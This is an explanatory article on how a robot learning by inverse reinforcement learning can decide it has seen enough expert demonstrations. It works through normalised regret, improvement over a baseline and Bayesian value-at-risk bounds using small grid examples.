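# Demonstration sufficiency: how a learning agent can bound its own performance from expert demonstrations

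## Learning from demonstrations when the reward is hidden

Demonstration sufficiency is the problem of deciding whether an agent that learns a task from demonstrations has received enough of them to perform the task well. It arises mostly in robotics. A person guides a robot across uneven ground a few times, or shows it how to put dishes away, and the robot must then either ask for another demonstration or start work. If the robot had a written scoring rule, it could attempt the task and check its score. Usually, though, the rule exists only in the preferences of the demonstrator, the person or program that shows the robot how to act, and demonstrators often cannot write it down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of driving, which they could do competently, although they did not believe they could specify how a driver should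 trade off speed, following distance and choice of lane.

Counting demonstrations cannot show whether there are enough, because the number needed depends on the learner. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares four learned policies on one pick-and-place task with a low-cost robot arm. With a few dozen demonstrations, a large pretrained model performed far better than the others, but with a hundred or more, a small network trained from scratch did at least as well. The researchers measured this by running the arm and scoring the results, which is not always possible. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) describe a hospital robot that has learned to lift a patient out of bed. Before the robot touches anyone, its operators would want a limit on how badly it might perform.

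Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose that the robot itself judge whether it has seen enough demonstrations. It infers a probability distribution over the rewards the demonstrator might have in mind, works out how well its own behaviour would do under them, and stops asking for demonstrations once a bad result is improbable enough.

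### A small navigation task

Researchers usually model such tasks as Markov decision processes. For example, a robot on a grid of two rows and four columns starts in the bottom left cell and has to reach the bottom right cell. The two cells between them are mud, and the top row is paved. Each cell is a state. In each state the robot picks an action, here a move to a neighbouring cell, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state. Every move succeeds on this grid, but in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments each action had a 30% chance of failing and producing a random move.

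A reward function assigns a number to each state. Suppose that a paved cell has a reward of −1, a muddy cell has a different negative reward, and the task ends at the goal with no further penalty. The robot multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. In this example, γ = 0.9.

A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects. The direct route crosses the start cell and both muddy cells, so if mud costs 3, its value is −(1 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3) = −6.13. The detour crosses the start cell and the four paved cells above, for a value of about −4.10. Regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the robot's policy under the same reward. A robot that takes the direct route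 when mud costs 3 has a regret of 2.03. Many papers call regret "expected value difference" or "policy loss".

### Rewards as weighted features

Most work on sufficiency assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each state s has a feature vector φ(s), and the reward is R(s) = w · φ(s), where w is a vector of weights. On the grid, φ is (1, 0) for pavement and (0, 1) for mud, and w = (−1, −3) if mud costs 3. The value of a policy π then splits into two parts:

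V = w · μ(π)

Here μ(π) is the vector of expected feature counts, the discounted amount of each feature that the robot encounters on average when it follows π. It is (1, 1.71) for the direct route and about (4.10, 0) for the detour. Feature counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, so the robot can reuse them to evaluate the policy under any other reward with one multiplication per feature. The following table gives the rounded results for four possible penalties for mud.

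| Cost of a muddy cell | Value of the direct route | Value of the detour | Regret of the direct route | Regret of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −3.05 | −4.10 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 1.5 | −3.57 | −4.10 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | −6.13 | −4.10 | 2.03 | 0 |
| 5 | −9.55 | −4.10 | 5.45 | 0 |

A reward that is linear in the features can still be a non-linear function of the state, because the features can be non-linear. Abbeel and Ng point out that one feature per state-action pair would allow any reward. The stronger assumption is that the robot has the right features. If the demonstrator also avoids cells near a sleeping dog, and no feature represents the dog, the robot will attribute the avoidance to mud or pavement.

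### Why the reward stays ambiguous

Suppose the demonstrator moves up from the start onto the pavement. If the demonstrator acts optimally, the detour must cost less than the direct route, so mud must cost more than about 1.81. Every cost above that is equally consistent with the move, so seeing the move again adds no information. A demonstration from the top right cell, directly above the goal, is even less useful, because moving down is best whatever mud costs.

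The scale of the reward is also ambiguous. If both terrains cost ten times as much, every choice stays the same, but every regret in the table grows tenfold. A limit on regret is therefore meaningless until someone fixes the scale. The table sets the cost of pavement to 1. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, which also excludes the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. Trinh and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector and also divide regret by the difference in value between the best policy and a random one.

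When rewards may depend on the next state as well as the current one, there are more ways to change the reward without changing the best policy. One of them, potential shaping, assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. In the discounted sum along any path, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ of the starting state. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

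In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identified exactly which rewards a learner cannot tell apart even with unlimited data. If the demonstrator acts optimally, the learner cannot distinguish rewards that have the same optimal actions in every state. The ambiguity is smaller if the demonstrator makes mistakes in a known way. The usual model is a softmax demonstrator, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. With β known, the only changes to the reward that the learner cannot detect are potential shaping and shifts of reward among possible next states that leave the expected reward of each action unchanged.

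The grid makes this less paradoxical. Compared with the detour, a first step into the mud loses 1.8 in value if the mud penalty is 3, and 3.6 if it is 5. In both cases, the best continuation is to climb straight back onto the pavement. At β = 1, the demonstrator moves up about 86% of the time with the smaller penalty and 97% with the larger. Enough repetitions would distinguish the two penalties, whereas a perfect demonstrator moves up every time under both. The noisy demonstrator's advantage depends on knowing β, however, because doubling β and halving every reward produces the same percentages. Skalse and colleagues caution that people are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly softmax.

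Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. A robot that cannot tell whether the penalty for mud is 3 or 5 will take the detour either way, with zero regret. This makes sufficiency attainable, since the robot only needs to rule out rewards until one policy is optimal, or nearly optimal, under all those that remain.

### Copying actions and inferring rewards

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, fits a model that predicts the demonstrator's action in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward that would explain the actions, and the agent then plans to maximise that reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the difference with a driver. Cloning reproduces the right turn at a particular intersection, while IRL tries to identify the features of the route that made the driver turn.

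Cloning is often the better tool. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) notes that cloning needs no model of the environment, takes less computation and data than learning a reward, and often suffices while the environment and the demonstrator's incentives stay the same. If either changes, a cloned policy must extrapolate to situations the demonstrations did not cover. An agent that has learned a reward can use it to plan. In route choice, for example, a planner can apply a learned preference for certain road types to a new destination, according to the review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026).

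Abbeel and Ng compared the approaches on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 regions, only a few of which carried a reward. One competing method copied the demonstrator's action in every state that appeared in the demonstrations and acted at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrated trajectories than their IRL method to approach the demonstrator's performance. Part of the IRL method's advantage came from its access to the transition probabilities and the boundaries between regions, which the copying method did not use.

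Transferring a reward also has limits. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned in one environment can be essentially unconstrained in another wherever the transition probabilities differ. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state, but a milder version of the problem appears with simple terrain costs. Mud costs of 3 and 5 lead to the same route on the small grid, but to different routes on a map where a detour is worthwhile only if mud costs more than 4, so demonstrations that suffice for one map may not suffice for another. Varied demonstrations help identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, for a class of randomised demonstrators, behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant.

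A reward is useful for judging sufficiency mainly because it measures how bad a mistake is. Counting the actions on which a cloned policy differs from the demonstrator does not measure regret. On the grid, taking the wrong route gives a regret of 0.53 if the penalty for mud is 1.5, and 5.45 if the penalty is 5. Good performance also does not require a faithful copy. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that in some problems a learner can match the demonstrator's reward even though it cannot reproduce the demonstrator's policy.

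### The formal definition

Trinh and colleagues define sufficiency for a set of demonstrations D, a policy π, a sufficiency threshold ε (the largest regret that the user will accept) and a confidence level α. The demonstrations are sufficient when

P( regret(π, R) ≤ ε | D ) ≥ α

where R is the demonstrator's unknown reward. The probability comes from the posterior, the agent's distribution over reward functions after seeing the demonstrations. The definition allows any policy. Trinh and colleagues use the MAP policy, which is the best policy for the single most probable reward, and set α to 0.95 in their main comparisons.

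Suppose the four mud costs in the table are the only possibilities and the robot initially considers them equally likely. It plans to take the detour, and the user accepts a regret of up to 0.6. Three of the four costs keep the regret within that limit, so the probability of meeting it is 0.75, below the required 0.95. If a demonstrator who never errs then moves up from the start, this rules out the costs of 1.2 and 1.5. The probability rises to 1, and the robot can declare the demonstration sufficient without knowing whether mud costs 3 or 5. If the demonstrator had instead moved down from the top right cell, the probability would have stayed at 0.75.

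Trinh and colleagues tested this behaviour in a small experiment with deliberately ambiguous demonstrations, some redundant and others compatible with many possible tasks. Their agent asked for more demonstrations when given ambiguous ones than when given informative ones, whereas a rule that stopped after a fixed number would have used the same number in both cases.

The probability in the definition is a degree of belief, and its accuracy depends on the agent's model, which includes the initial distribution over rewards, the assumed β and the list of features. Trinh and colleagues also assume that the robot can translate the demonstrated states and actions into its own, and that it can compute good policies. If the true penalty for mud is 1.3 and the demonstrator moved up from the start by mistake, the robot in the example will report certainty while its regret is about 0.87. This is a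 false declaration, which means that the agent declares its demonstrations sufficient although its true regret exceeds ε.

### How the idea developed

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first IRL algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and identified a key difficulty, which is that many rewards can explain the same behavior. Abbeel and Ng found a way around it four years later. If a policy's feature counts are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, their values differ by at most ε under every weight vector of length 1 or less, so the policy does about as well as the demonstrator whatever the true weights are. Their algorithm repeatedly finds weights under which the demonstrator outperforms all policies found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and stops when the margin is small. They also proved a bound on the number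 of demonstrated trajectories that suffices.

A guarantee of this kind applies equally to all rewards, including those that the demonstrations make very unlikely. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir replaced the search for one reward with a probability distribution over all of them. To show why this was needed, they gave an example in which an optimal action can lead to any of three states, so a high reward in any of them would explain the behaviour. To choose a policy, they averaged the reward over this distribution and proved that the best policy for that average minimises expected regret.

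In a 2018 conference paper, Brown and Niekum used the same distribution to assess a policy instead of choosing one. They computed the policy's regret under many sampled rewards and bounded a high quantile of the results, known as the value-at-risk. They noted that a robot could request more demonstrations if the bound was too high. Trinh and colleagues turned this idea into a stopping rule in work first posted in 2022 and published in March 2024. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has since connected the bound to the choice of the next demonstration. It proves that if a policy has a significant probability of high regret, then in some state it has a significant probability of choosing badly.

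### What different kinds of evidence can settle

True regret can be calculated only when the reward is known, which limits what each kind of evidence can show. A proof can establish how many demonstrations suffice for every task that meets its assumptions, but not whether a particular kitchen or road meets them. In a simulation, the experimenters choose the reward, so they can calculate the true regret and count how often the agent wrongly declares that it has seen enough demonstrations. These counts apply only to demonstrators like the simulated ones. Tests with faulty demonstrators show how quickly these errors increase when the agent's model of the demonstrator is wrong. Tests on larger tasks show whether the agent can still compute a useful bound when exact planning is infeasible.

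User studies add people who choose their own demonstrations and can judge the result, although a user can be satisfied even when regret is high. Trials on physical robots add errors of perception and movement, often in tasks with no known reward to check against. Abbeel and Ng also lacked a reward to check against in a simulated driving experiment. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. The algorithm visibly reproduced every style, but they could not report how well it had done because none of the styles had a true reward.

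## Two measures of good enough: normalised regret and improvement over a baseline

The definition of sufficiency depends on ε, the largest regret that the user will accept, which the user has to state as a number. Brown and Niekum described the aim as having enough demonstrations to ensure "a desired safety level", but the reward that the robot infers has no fixed scale, so it provides no fixed unit for that level.

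Researchers can fix the scale of the weights by convention, but the regret then depends on which convention they choose. In the grid with a mud cost of 3, the weights are (−1, −3) and the direct route has a regret of 2.03. This regret becomes 0.51 if the absolute values of the weights must sum to 1, as Brown and Niekum require, and 0.64 if the weight vector must have length 1, as Trinh and colleagues require. A user who sets ε at 0.6 would accept the direct route under the first convention and reject it under the second. The discount factor also affects how large a given regret is relative to the total reward. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9 and to 100 when γ is 0.99, so a regret of 1 is 10% of the total in the first case and 1% in the second.

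### Normalised regret

Trinh and colleagues therefore divide the robot's regret by the regret of a random policy:

normalised regret = (V* − V_robot) / (V* − V_random)

Here V* is the value of the best policy, V_robot is the value of the robot's policy, and V_random is the value of a policy that chooses each action with equal probability in every state. All three values use the same reward function. Papers call this measure normalised expected value difference (nEVD).

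Suppose the best policy has a value of 10, the random policy 2 and the robot's policy 8. The robot's policy falls 2 short of the best and the random policy falls 8 short, so the robot's normalised regret is 2/8, or 0.25. The robot has closed three quarters of the gap between the random policy and the best one. A normalised regret of 0 means the robot's policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than random.

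Multiplying every reward by ten leaves normalised regret unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten. Adding the same amount to every value also has no effect, because the amount cancels in both subtractions. Potential shaping is one such change, since it shifts the values of all policies equally. This invariance is an advantage because a demonstrator's behaviour cannot reveal these changes to the reward, or can reveal them only if β is known.

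Normalised regret compares the robot's policy with the best policy under the demonstrator's reward, which may be better than anything the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator's behaviour had a value of 7 in this example, its normalised regret would be 0.375, and the robot would have outperformed it. Brown and Niekum measure loss this way because it works when demonstrations are noisy or incomplete, and because it covers every state in which the robot might start, including those where no demonstration began. However, the value is an average over starting states, so regret can be low even if the robot behaves poorly from a rare one.

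The table below shows normalised regret for the small grid. A robot that moves at random crosses both terrains before it reaches the goal, so its value also falls as the penalty for mud increases.

| Cost of a muddy cell | Value of random moves | Normalised regret of the direct route | Normalised regret of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −7.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | −8.33 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | −11.41 | 0.28 | 0 |
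| 5 | −15.53 | 0.48 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.25, the detour is acceptable at all four costs, so the robot could take it without seeing any demonstration. With a limit of 0.2, the robot would first need demonstrations that make the cost of 1.2 sufficiently improbable.

### Improvement over a baseline

Sometimes the robot's operators already have a policy, and they want to know whether the learned one is better. The existing policy may be in use already, or it may be one that they know to be safe but mediocre. For this case Trinh and colleagues measure the gain in value as a fraction of the baseline's value:

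improvement = (V_robot − V_base) / V_base

If the baseline has a value of 5 and the robot's policy a value of 8, the improvement is 60%. Like normalised regret, the percentage does not change when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number.

It does change when every reward increases by a constant. Suppose the task never ends, γ is 0.9, and every state's reward increases by 1. Every policy's value then increases by 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and every policy keeps its rank.

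| | Original reward | Reward plus 1 in every state |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 10 | 20 |
| Robot's policy | 8 | 18 |
| Baseline policy | 5 | 15 |
| Random policy | 2 | 12 |
| Normalised regret | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Improvement over the baseline | 60% | 20% |

A user who asks for a 50% improvement would accept the robot's policy under the original reward and reject it once the constant is added, although the robot behaves identically and is 3 units better than the baseline in both cases. More demonstrations cannot show which percentage is right, because both optimal and softmax demonstrators choose by the differences in value between actions, which the constant does not change. Fixing the length of the weight vector does not help, since it sets the scale of the reward and not its zero point. The problem can arise even with a few simple features. For example, if every state has exactly one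 type of terrain, adding the same number to every terrain weight adds a constant reward everywhere.

In a task that ends, adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the robot keeps collecting it after the end. On the grid, adding 1 to every cell except the goal would reward the robot for taking longer. With a mud penalty of 1.5, the direct route was better by 0.53, but after the change the detour would be better by about 0.86. This is a different task, and the robot can use demonstrations to distinguish it from the original.

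A percentage improvement makes most sense when a value of zero has a natural meaning. If a policy's value is the number of parcels it delivers, going from 5 to 8 means delivering 60% more parcels. A reward inferred from demonstrations rarely has a natural zero.

### Baselines with negative or very high values

The formula for improvement gives the wrong sign when the baseline's value is negative. If the baseline has a value of −5 and the robot's policy has a value of −2, the policy is better by 3, but its improvement is 3 / −5 = −60%. A policy with a value of −8, which is worse than the baseline, would score +60%. With a required improvement of 20%, the rule would approve the worse policy and reject the better one.

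Negative values are common because many navigation tasks give a negative reward for every step. Trinh and colleagues introduce their method with a grid in which ordinary cells have a small negative reward and other cells have a large negative reward. All the values on the mud grid are negative too. If the direct route is the baseline and the reward for mud is −3, a robot that switches to the better route has an "improvement" of −33%.

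The problem becomes worse when the agent considers many rewards at once. Trinh and colleagues start from a uniform distribution over weight vectors of length 1, so any vector w is as probable as −w. Before the first demonstration, a baseline therefore has a negative value under half of the possible rewards. Demonstrations change this proportion, but as long as both signs remain plausible, the agent is combining percentages in which a high number sometimes means a better policy and sometimes a worse one. A baseline value of zero makes the formula undefined, and a value close to zero can turn a trivial difference into a very large percentage.

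The published definition divides by V_base without taking the absolute value or requiring it to be positive, so anyone who implements it needs to add a safeguard. Dividing by the absolute value corrects the sign, so the robot that raises the value from −5 to −2 scores +60%, but the measure is still sensitive to added constants. The 2022 version of Trinh and colleagues' paper also gives a more general formula, in which any normalising factor can replace the baseline's value in the denominator. One option is V* − V_random, the denominator of normalised regret. In the example with values of 10, 8, 5 and 2, the improvement would then be 3 / 8, or 0.375, with or without the added constant. Normalised regret falls by the same amount, from 0.625 to 0.25, when the robot's policy replaces the baseline.

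A good baseline can also make the required percentage unattainable. The largest possible improvement over a positive baseline is V* / V_base − 1. When V* is 10, that is 100% for a baseline of 5 but about 5% for a baseline of 9.5. A robot that must improve on 9.5 by 20% can be expected to keep asking for demonstrations indefinitely, even after it has found the best policy. The best policy always meets a limit on normalised regret, because its regret is zero.

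### Where normalised regret misleads

Normalised regret depends on how badly a random policy does, which may have little to do with what the user cares about. Suppose the best policy has a value of 10 and the robot's policy a value of 0. If the random policy has a value of 2, the robot's normalised regret is 10 / 8, or 1.25. Any policy worse than random scores above 1. If the random policy instead has a value of −90, the same robot has a normalised regret of 10 / 100, or 0.1. It would look excellent because random movement in this task does so much damage, for example by knocking things over.

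The list of available actions can have the same effect. Consider a single decision among three actions with rewards of 10, 8 and 0. A random choice is worth 6 on average, so a robot that picks the action worth 8 has a normalised regret of 2 / 4, or 0.5. If the designers add a fourth action with a reward of −58, the random average drops to −10 and the robot's normalised regret drops to 2 / 20, or 0.1, even though it still picks the same action. A given limit on normalised regret can therefore be easier for one robot to meet than for another that performs the same task with different controls.

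If a random policy is as good as the best one, the denominator is zero. Because the random policy tries every action, this can happen only if every action is optimal in every state the robot can reach. All policies then have equal value, so the robot's regret is also zero and the formula gives 0 / 0. This should count as zero regret, but Trinh and colleagues' pseudocode divides without checking for it. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0 / 0 produces "not a number", which never tests as greater than a threshold. The robot in the pseudocode continues only if its bound exceeds the threshold, so a literal implementation could stop because of an arithmetic error.

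Near-ties matter more in practice. If the best and random policies differ by 0.001 under some reward and the robot loses 0.0008, its normalised regret is 0.8. Under another reward, the gap might be 10 and the robot's loss 1, which gives a normalised regret of only 0.1 even though the loss is over a thousand times larger. A robot that uses normalised regret may therefore ask for demonstrations to resolve a difference that hardly affects the outcome. Raw regret on a fixed scale would ignore that difference, but its threshold would be harder to interpret, as the two conventions for scaling weights showed.

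### An upper bound for regret and a lower bound for improvement

The robot does not know the reward, so each measure has a different value under each reward that it considers plausible. To declare sufficiency, it needs a cautious summary of these values. For regret, Trinh and colleagues use a high quantile, the α-value-at-risk, so that the robot is unlikely to underestimate its loss. The robot stops asking for demonstrations once this upper bound is below the threshold. For improvement, the risk is overestimating the gain, so they use a low quantile and the robot stops once this lower bound is above the threshold.

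Suppose the robot considers 100 rewards equally likely and α is 0.95. If its normalised regret is at most 0.2 under 95 of them, it can report an upper bound of 0.2, even if its regret under the other five is much higher. If its improvement is at least 20% under 95 of them, it can report a lower bound of 20%, whatever the average improvement is. Trinh and colleagues' 2022 version calls this lower bound the "α-best-case" value, which is a confusing name for a pessimistic estimate. Here it is roughly the fifth percentile of improvement across the 100 rewards.

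Whichever measure the robot uses, an overly cautious bound makes it require more demonstrations than necessary, while an overly optimistic one can lead it to declare wrongly that it has seen enough. The robot calculates the bound from a limited number of rewards sampled from the posterior, so the bound also has to allow for sampling error.

### When each measure suits

Trinh and colleagues recommend normalised regret when no baseline exists, or when the user mainly wants to minimise the loss relative to the best policy. They recommend improvement when the user can supply a baseline and wants to beat it. The two measures can disagree sharply. If V* is 10 and the baseline and random policies both have a value of 2, a robot with a value of 4 has an improvement of 100%, because it doubles the value of a very poor baseline, but its normalised regret is 0.75. If the baseline's value is instead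 9.5 and the robot's is 9.8, the improvement is only about 3%, but the normalised regret is 0.025.

Which measure to use depends on the decision the user faces. Someone deploying a robot for the first time needs to know how much worse its policy might be than the best one, which a comparison with a weak baseline would not show. Someone who already runs a slow but reliable robot is deciding whether to replace its policy, and a modest improvement could justify the change even if the new policy is still much worse than the best one. A user can also require both a limit on regret and a minimum improvement.

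A learned policy can beat a safe baseline and still be unsafe. Both measures use expected value, so a policy can score well by saving time on most runs while failing badly on a few. To prevent this, the features have to represent those failures and the inferred reward has to penalise them enough. If the baseline is safe for reasons that the features omit, the robot can replace it with a dangerous policy and report an improvement.

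### Choosing a threshold

Trinh and colleagues let the user choose the threshold. In their experiments, they tested limits on normalised regret up to 0.5, half the regret of a random policy, and considered anything higher unreasonable. They left out a limit of zero because they did not expect the learned policy to match the best one exactly. This range was chosen for testing and does not establish how much regret a hospital or a warehouse should accept.

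Designers can choose ε by considering mistakes that the user can picture. They can write down a few plausible rewards, calculate the normalised regret of some acceptable and unacceptable policies under each, and set ε between the two groups. On the grid, crossing the mud has a normalised regret of 0.28 if mud costs 3 and 0.48 if it costs 5, so a user who considers that mistake unacceptable at either cost needs an ε below 0.28. If taking an unnecessary detour is tolerable even when mud costs only 1.2, ε has to be at least 0.22. Any value between 0.22 and 0.28 separates the two mistakes. The designers would have to repeat the exercise after changing the task or the available actions, since either can change the value of the random policy.

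To set the required improvement, the user can start from the cost of switching policies. If retraining staff and inspecting the robot would cancel out a 10% gain, the required improvement should be above 10%. It should also be achievable, which the user can check by calculating V* / V_base − 1 under several plausible rewards. A required improvement of 100% means doing twice as well as the baseline, which Trinh and colleagues found comparatively difficult in their simulations.

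The confidence level α is a separate choice. Brown and Niekum suggest basing it on the possibility of catastrophic failure and the user's aversion to risk, and note that value-at-risk applications commonly use 0.9 or more. Raising α does not limit how badly a policy can perform in the remaining cases. With α = 0.95, a policy can satisfy the rule even if it would be disastrous under 4% of the posterior.

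### Policy improvement when rewards are observed

Raw units are much less of a problem when the agent can record the reward. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a method for learning a better policy from stored data. The user chooses a minimum performance, ρ−, and an error probability, δ. The method guarantees that the probability of returning a policy that performs below ρ− is at most δ. If the reward is money, ρ− is an amount of money, and the user can set it at or above what the current policy earns. The method doesn't divide by the baseline's value, so a negative baseline causes no difficulty.

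The guarantee depends on a method for evaluating a policy before anyone runs it, which the three researchers described in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). The method uses trajectories from other policies to calculate a lower confidence bound on the new policy's expected return. Like Trinh and colleagues' measure of improvement, it uses a lower bound because overestimating a gain is the dangerous error.

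The uncertainty has a different source, however. Thomas and colleagues know the reward for each recorded step but have only a limited sample of what can happen, so more data of the same kind narrows the bound. A robot that learns from demonstrations may know exactly how its environment works and still be unsure what the demonstrator wants. Repeating a demonstration may then add no information, as on the small grid.

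Repeated testing also affects the two guarantees differently. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* includes a version that runs the method repeatedly to produce a series of improvements, and each run adds another chance of error. The original paper gave 2δ as the limit on the total error probability, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ for k runs, with a maximum of 1. At δ = 0.05, the limit is 50% after ten runs and 100%, which guarantees nothing, after twenty. If the runs were independent, the limit after ten would be about 40%, but they share training data, and Thomas left open whether the lower figure holds.

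A robot that checks for sufficiency after every demonstration is also testing repeatedly. Its posterior already accounts for everything it has seen, so stopping at the first favourable result does not invalidate the stated probability, as long as the robot calculates the posterior accurately and its initial distribution over rewards and its model of the demonstrator are correct. Thomas and colleagues need neither of those last two assumptions, because they have the recorded rewards.

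## How the agent computes a bound on its own regret

The stopping rule of Trinh and colleagues relies on the bound that Brown and Niekum developed. After each new demonstration, the robot goes through six steps:

1. It updates the posterior, its probability distribution over rewards.
2. It draws a large number N of rewards from the posterior and notes the most probable one.
3. It plans the best policy for that most probable reward (the MAP policy).
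4. It calculates the regret of this policy under each of the N sampled rewards.
5. It sorts the N regrets and picks one near the top of the list, at a position that depends only on N and the chosen confidence levels.
6. It stops if this value is at most ε, and otherwise asks for another demonstration.

### A decision between two routes

In a small example, a robot can reach its goal by a short route over two white cells and one red cell, or by a detour over six white cells. Each white cell carries a penalty of 1. The red cell's penalty is 2, 4 or 8, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. Without discounting, the total penalty is 4, 6 or 10 for the short route and always 6 for the detour. The user accepts a regret of up to 1. The example uses raw regret because the white-cell penalty fixes the scale. Normalised regret would be 0/0 if the red penalty is 4, since both routes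 are then equally good.

The demonstrator takes the detour. To learn from this, the robot needs to know how probable that choice is under each possible reward. Bayesian IRL usually takes this likelihood from the softmax model of the demonstrator:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

As before, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting optimally, and the sum runs over all available actions b. If red costs 2, the detour has a value of −6 and the short route −4. With β = 1, the demonstrator takes the detour with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or about 0.12. The detour is a mistake under this cost, but the model still gives it a nonzero probability.

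Bayes' rule then multiplies the initial probability of each reward by the likelihood of the demonstrated actions, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × the product of P(a | s, R) over all demonstrated pairs (s, a)

| Cost of a red cell | Regret of the detour | Probability that the demonstrator takes the detour | Posterior after one detour | Posterior after two detours |
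|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.312 | 0.203 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.613 | 0.785 |

After one demonstration, the most probable cost of red is 8, so the robot plans to take the detour. This would be wrong only if red costs 2, which has probability 0.074.

The α-value-at-risk (α-VaR) of the regret is the smallest level that the regret stays at or below with probability at least α:

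VaR_α = min { x : P(regret ≤ x | D) ≥ α }

The detour has zero regret with probability 0.926, so the 0.90-VaR is 0 and a robot with α = 0.90 stops. The 0.95-VaR is 2, above the limit of 1, so a robot with α = 0.95 requests another demonstration. If the demonstrator takes the detour again, the probability of a cost of 2 drops to 0.012. This is enough for α = 0.95, but α = 0.99 would require a third detour. Comparing the α-VaR with ε is equivalent to applying the formal definition of sufficiency, because the α-VaR is at most ε exactly when the regret is at most ε with probability at least α.

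Neither the average regret nor the worst case would work well here. The average regret of the detour is 0.67 before any demonstration, so a robot that compared the average with the limit of 1 would accept the detour without seeing one. The worst-case regret is 2 and never falls, because at any finite β the softmax model gives every choice some probability under every reward. Demonstrations can make a regret of 2 very improbable but can never rule it out, so a rule based on the worst case would never let the robot stop.

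The number of demonstrations the robot needs also depends on which route it sees. If the demonstrator had taken the short route, the most probable cost of red would have been 2, and the robot would have planned to take that route too. That plan is wrong only if red costs 8, which would then have a probability of 0.013, so one demonstration would have been enough at α = 0.95.

### Assumptions in the update

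The prior, which is the initial distribution over rewards, can change the number of demonstrations required. If the robot had begun with a probability of 0.8 for a cost of 2 and 0.1 for each of the other costs, it would have needed three detours instead of two at α = 0.95. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the designers know nothing about the reward, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably have negligible rewards. For planning tasks with a few valuable goal states, they suggest a Beta prior, which favours rewards at the extremes. They also constructed a prior for adventure games, where similar states tend to have similar rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, two states that differ only in whether a door is locked have the same reward. Brown and Niekum use uniform priors over the weights, as do Trinh and colleagues. Brown and Niekum left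 the effect of other priors to future work.

The parameter β determines how much the robot learns from each demonstration. At β = 0, the robot assumes the demonstrator chooses at random, so the posterior never changes. At β = 10, a single detour reduces the probability of a cost of 2 to almost nothing, so setting β too high makes the robot stop too early.

The denominator of the softmax formula generally differs from one reward to another, but Ramachandran and Amir folded it into a constant. In the two-route example, the detour has a value of −6 whatever the penalty for red. Without the denominator, the detour's likelihood would be the same under all three penalties, and the robot would learn nothing from the demonstration. The denominator makes the detour informative because it includes the value of the route that the demonstrator rejected. Brown and Niekum, and Trinh and colleagues, calculate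 the denominator separately for each reward.

Multiplying the likelihoods treats each demonstrated action as independent evidence once the reward is known. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by assuming that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy and is not exploring. Independence is plausible if mistakes are slips, such as pushing a joystick the wrong way, because two identical slips are much less probable than one. It is less plausible if the demonstrator has not noticed the short route, because they would then take the detour every time and the robot would grow more confident without good reason.

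Implementations handle repeated demonstrations differently. Brown and Niekum remove duplicate state-action pairs because they found that the likelihood can be sensitive to pairs that appear much more often than others. In their implementation, a second detour would leave the probability of a cost of 2 at 0.074, so the robot would never pass at α = 0.95 by watching the same choice again. Trinh and colleagues call a repeated demonstration redundant and say it gives no new information, but under their softmax formula it does give information if the robot counts it twice. A designer therefore has to decide whether repeats count, which in the two-route example determines whether the robot ever stops.

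### Sampling rewards from the posterior

The robot can list the whole posterior when there are only three possible costs, but not when there are eight features with continuous weights. It instead draws samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the possible rewards. At each step, the robot proposes a small change to the current weights and compares the posterior probabilities of the new and old rewards. If the new reward is more probable, the robot moves to it. If it is less probable, the robot moves with a probability equal to the new reward's posterior probability divided by the old one's, and otherwise stays put. In the long run, the walk visits each region of rewards in proportion to its posterior probability.

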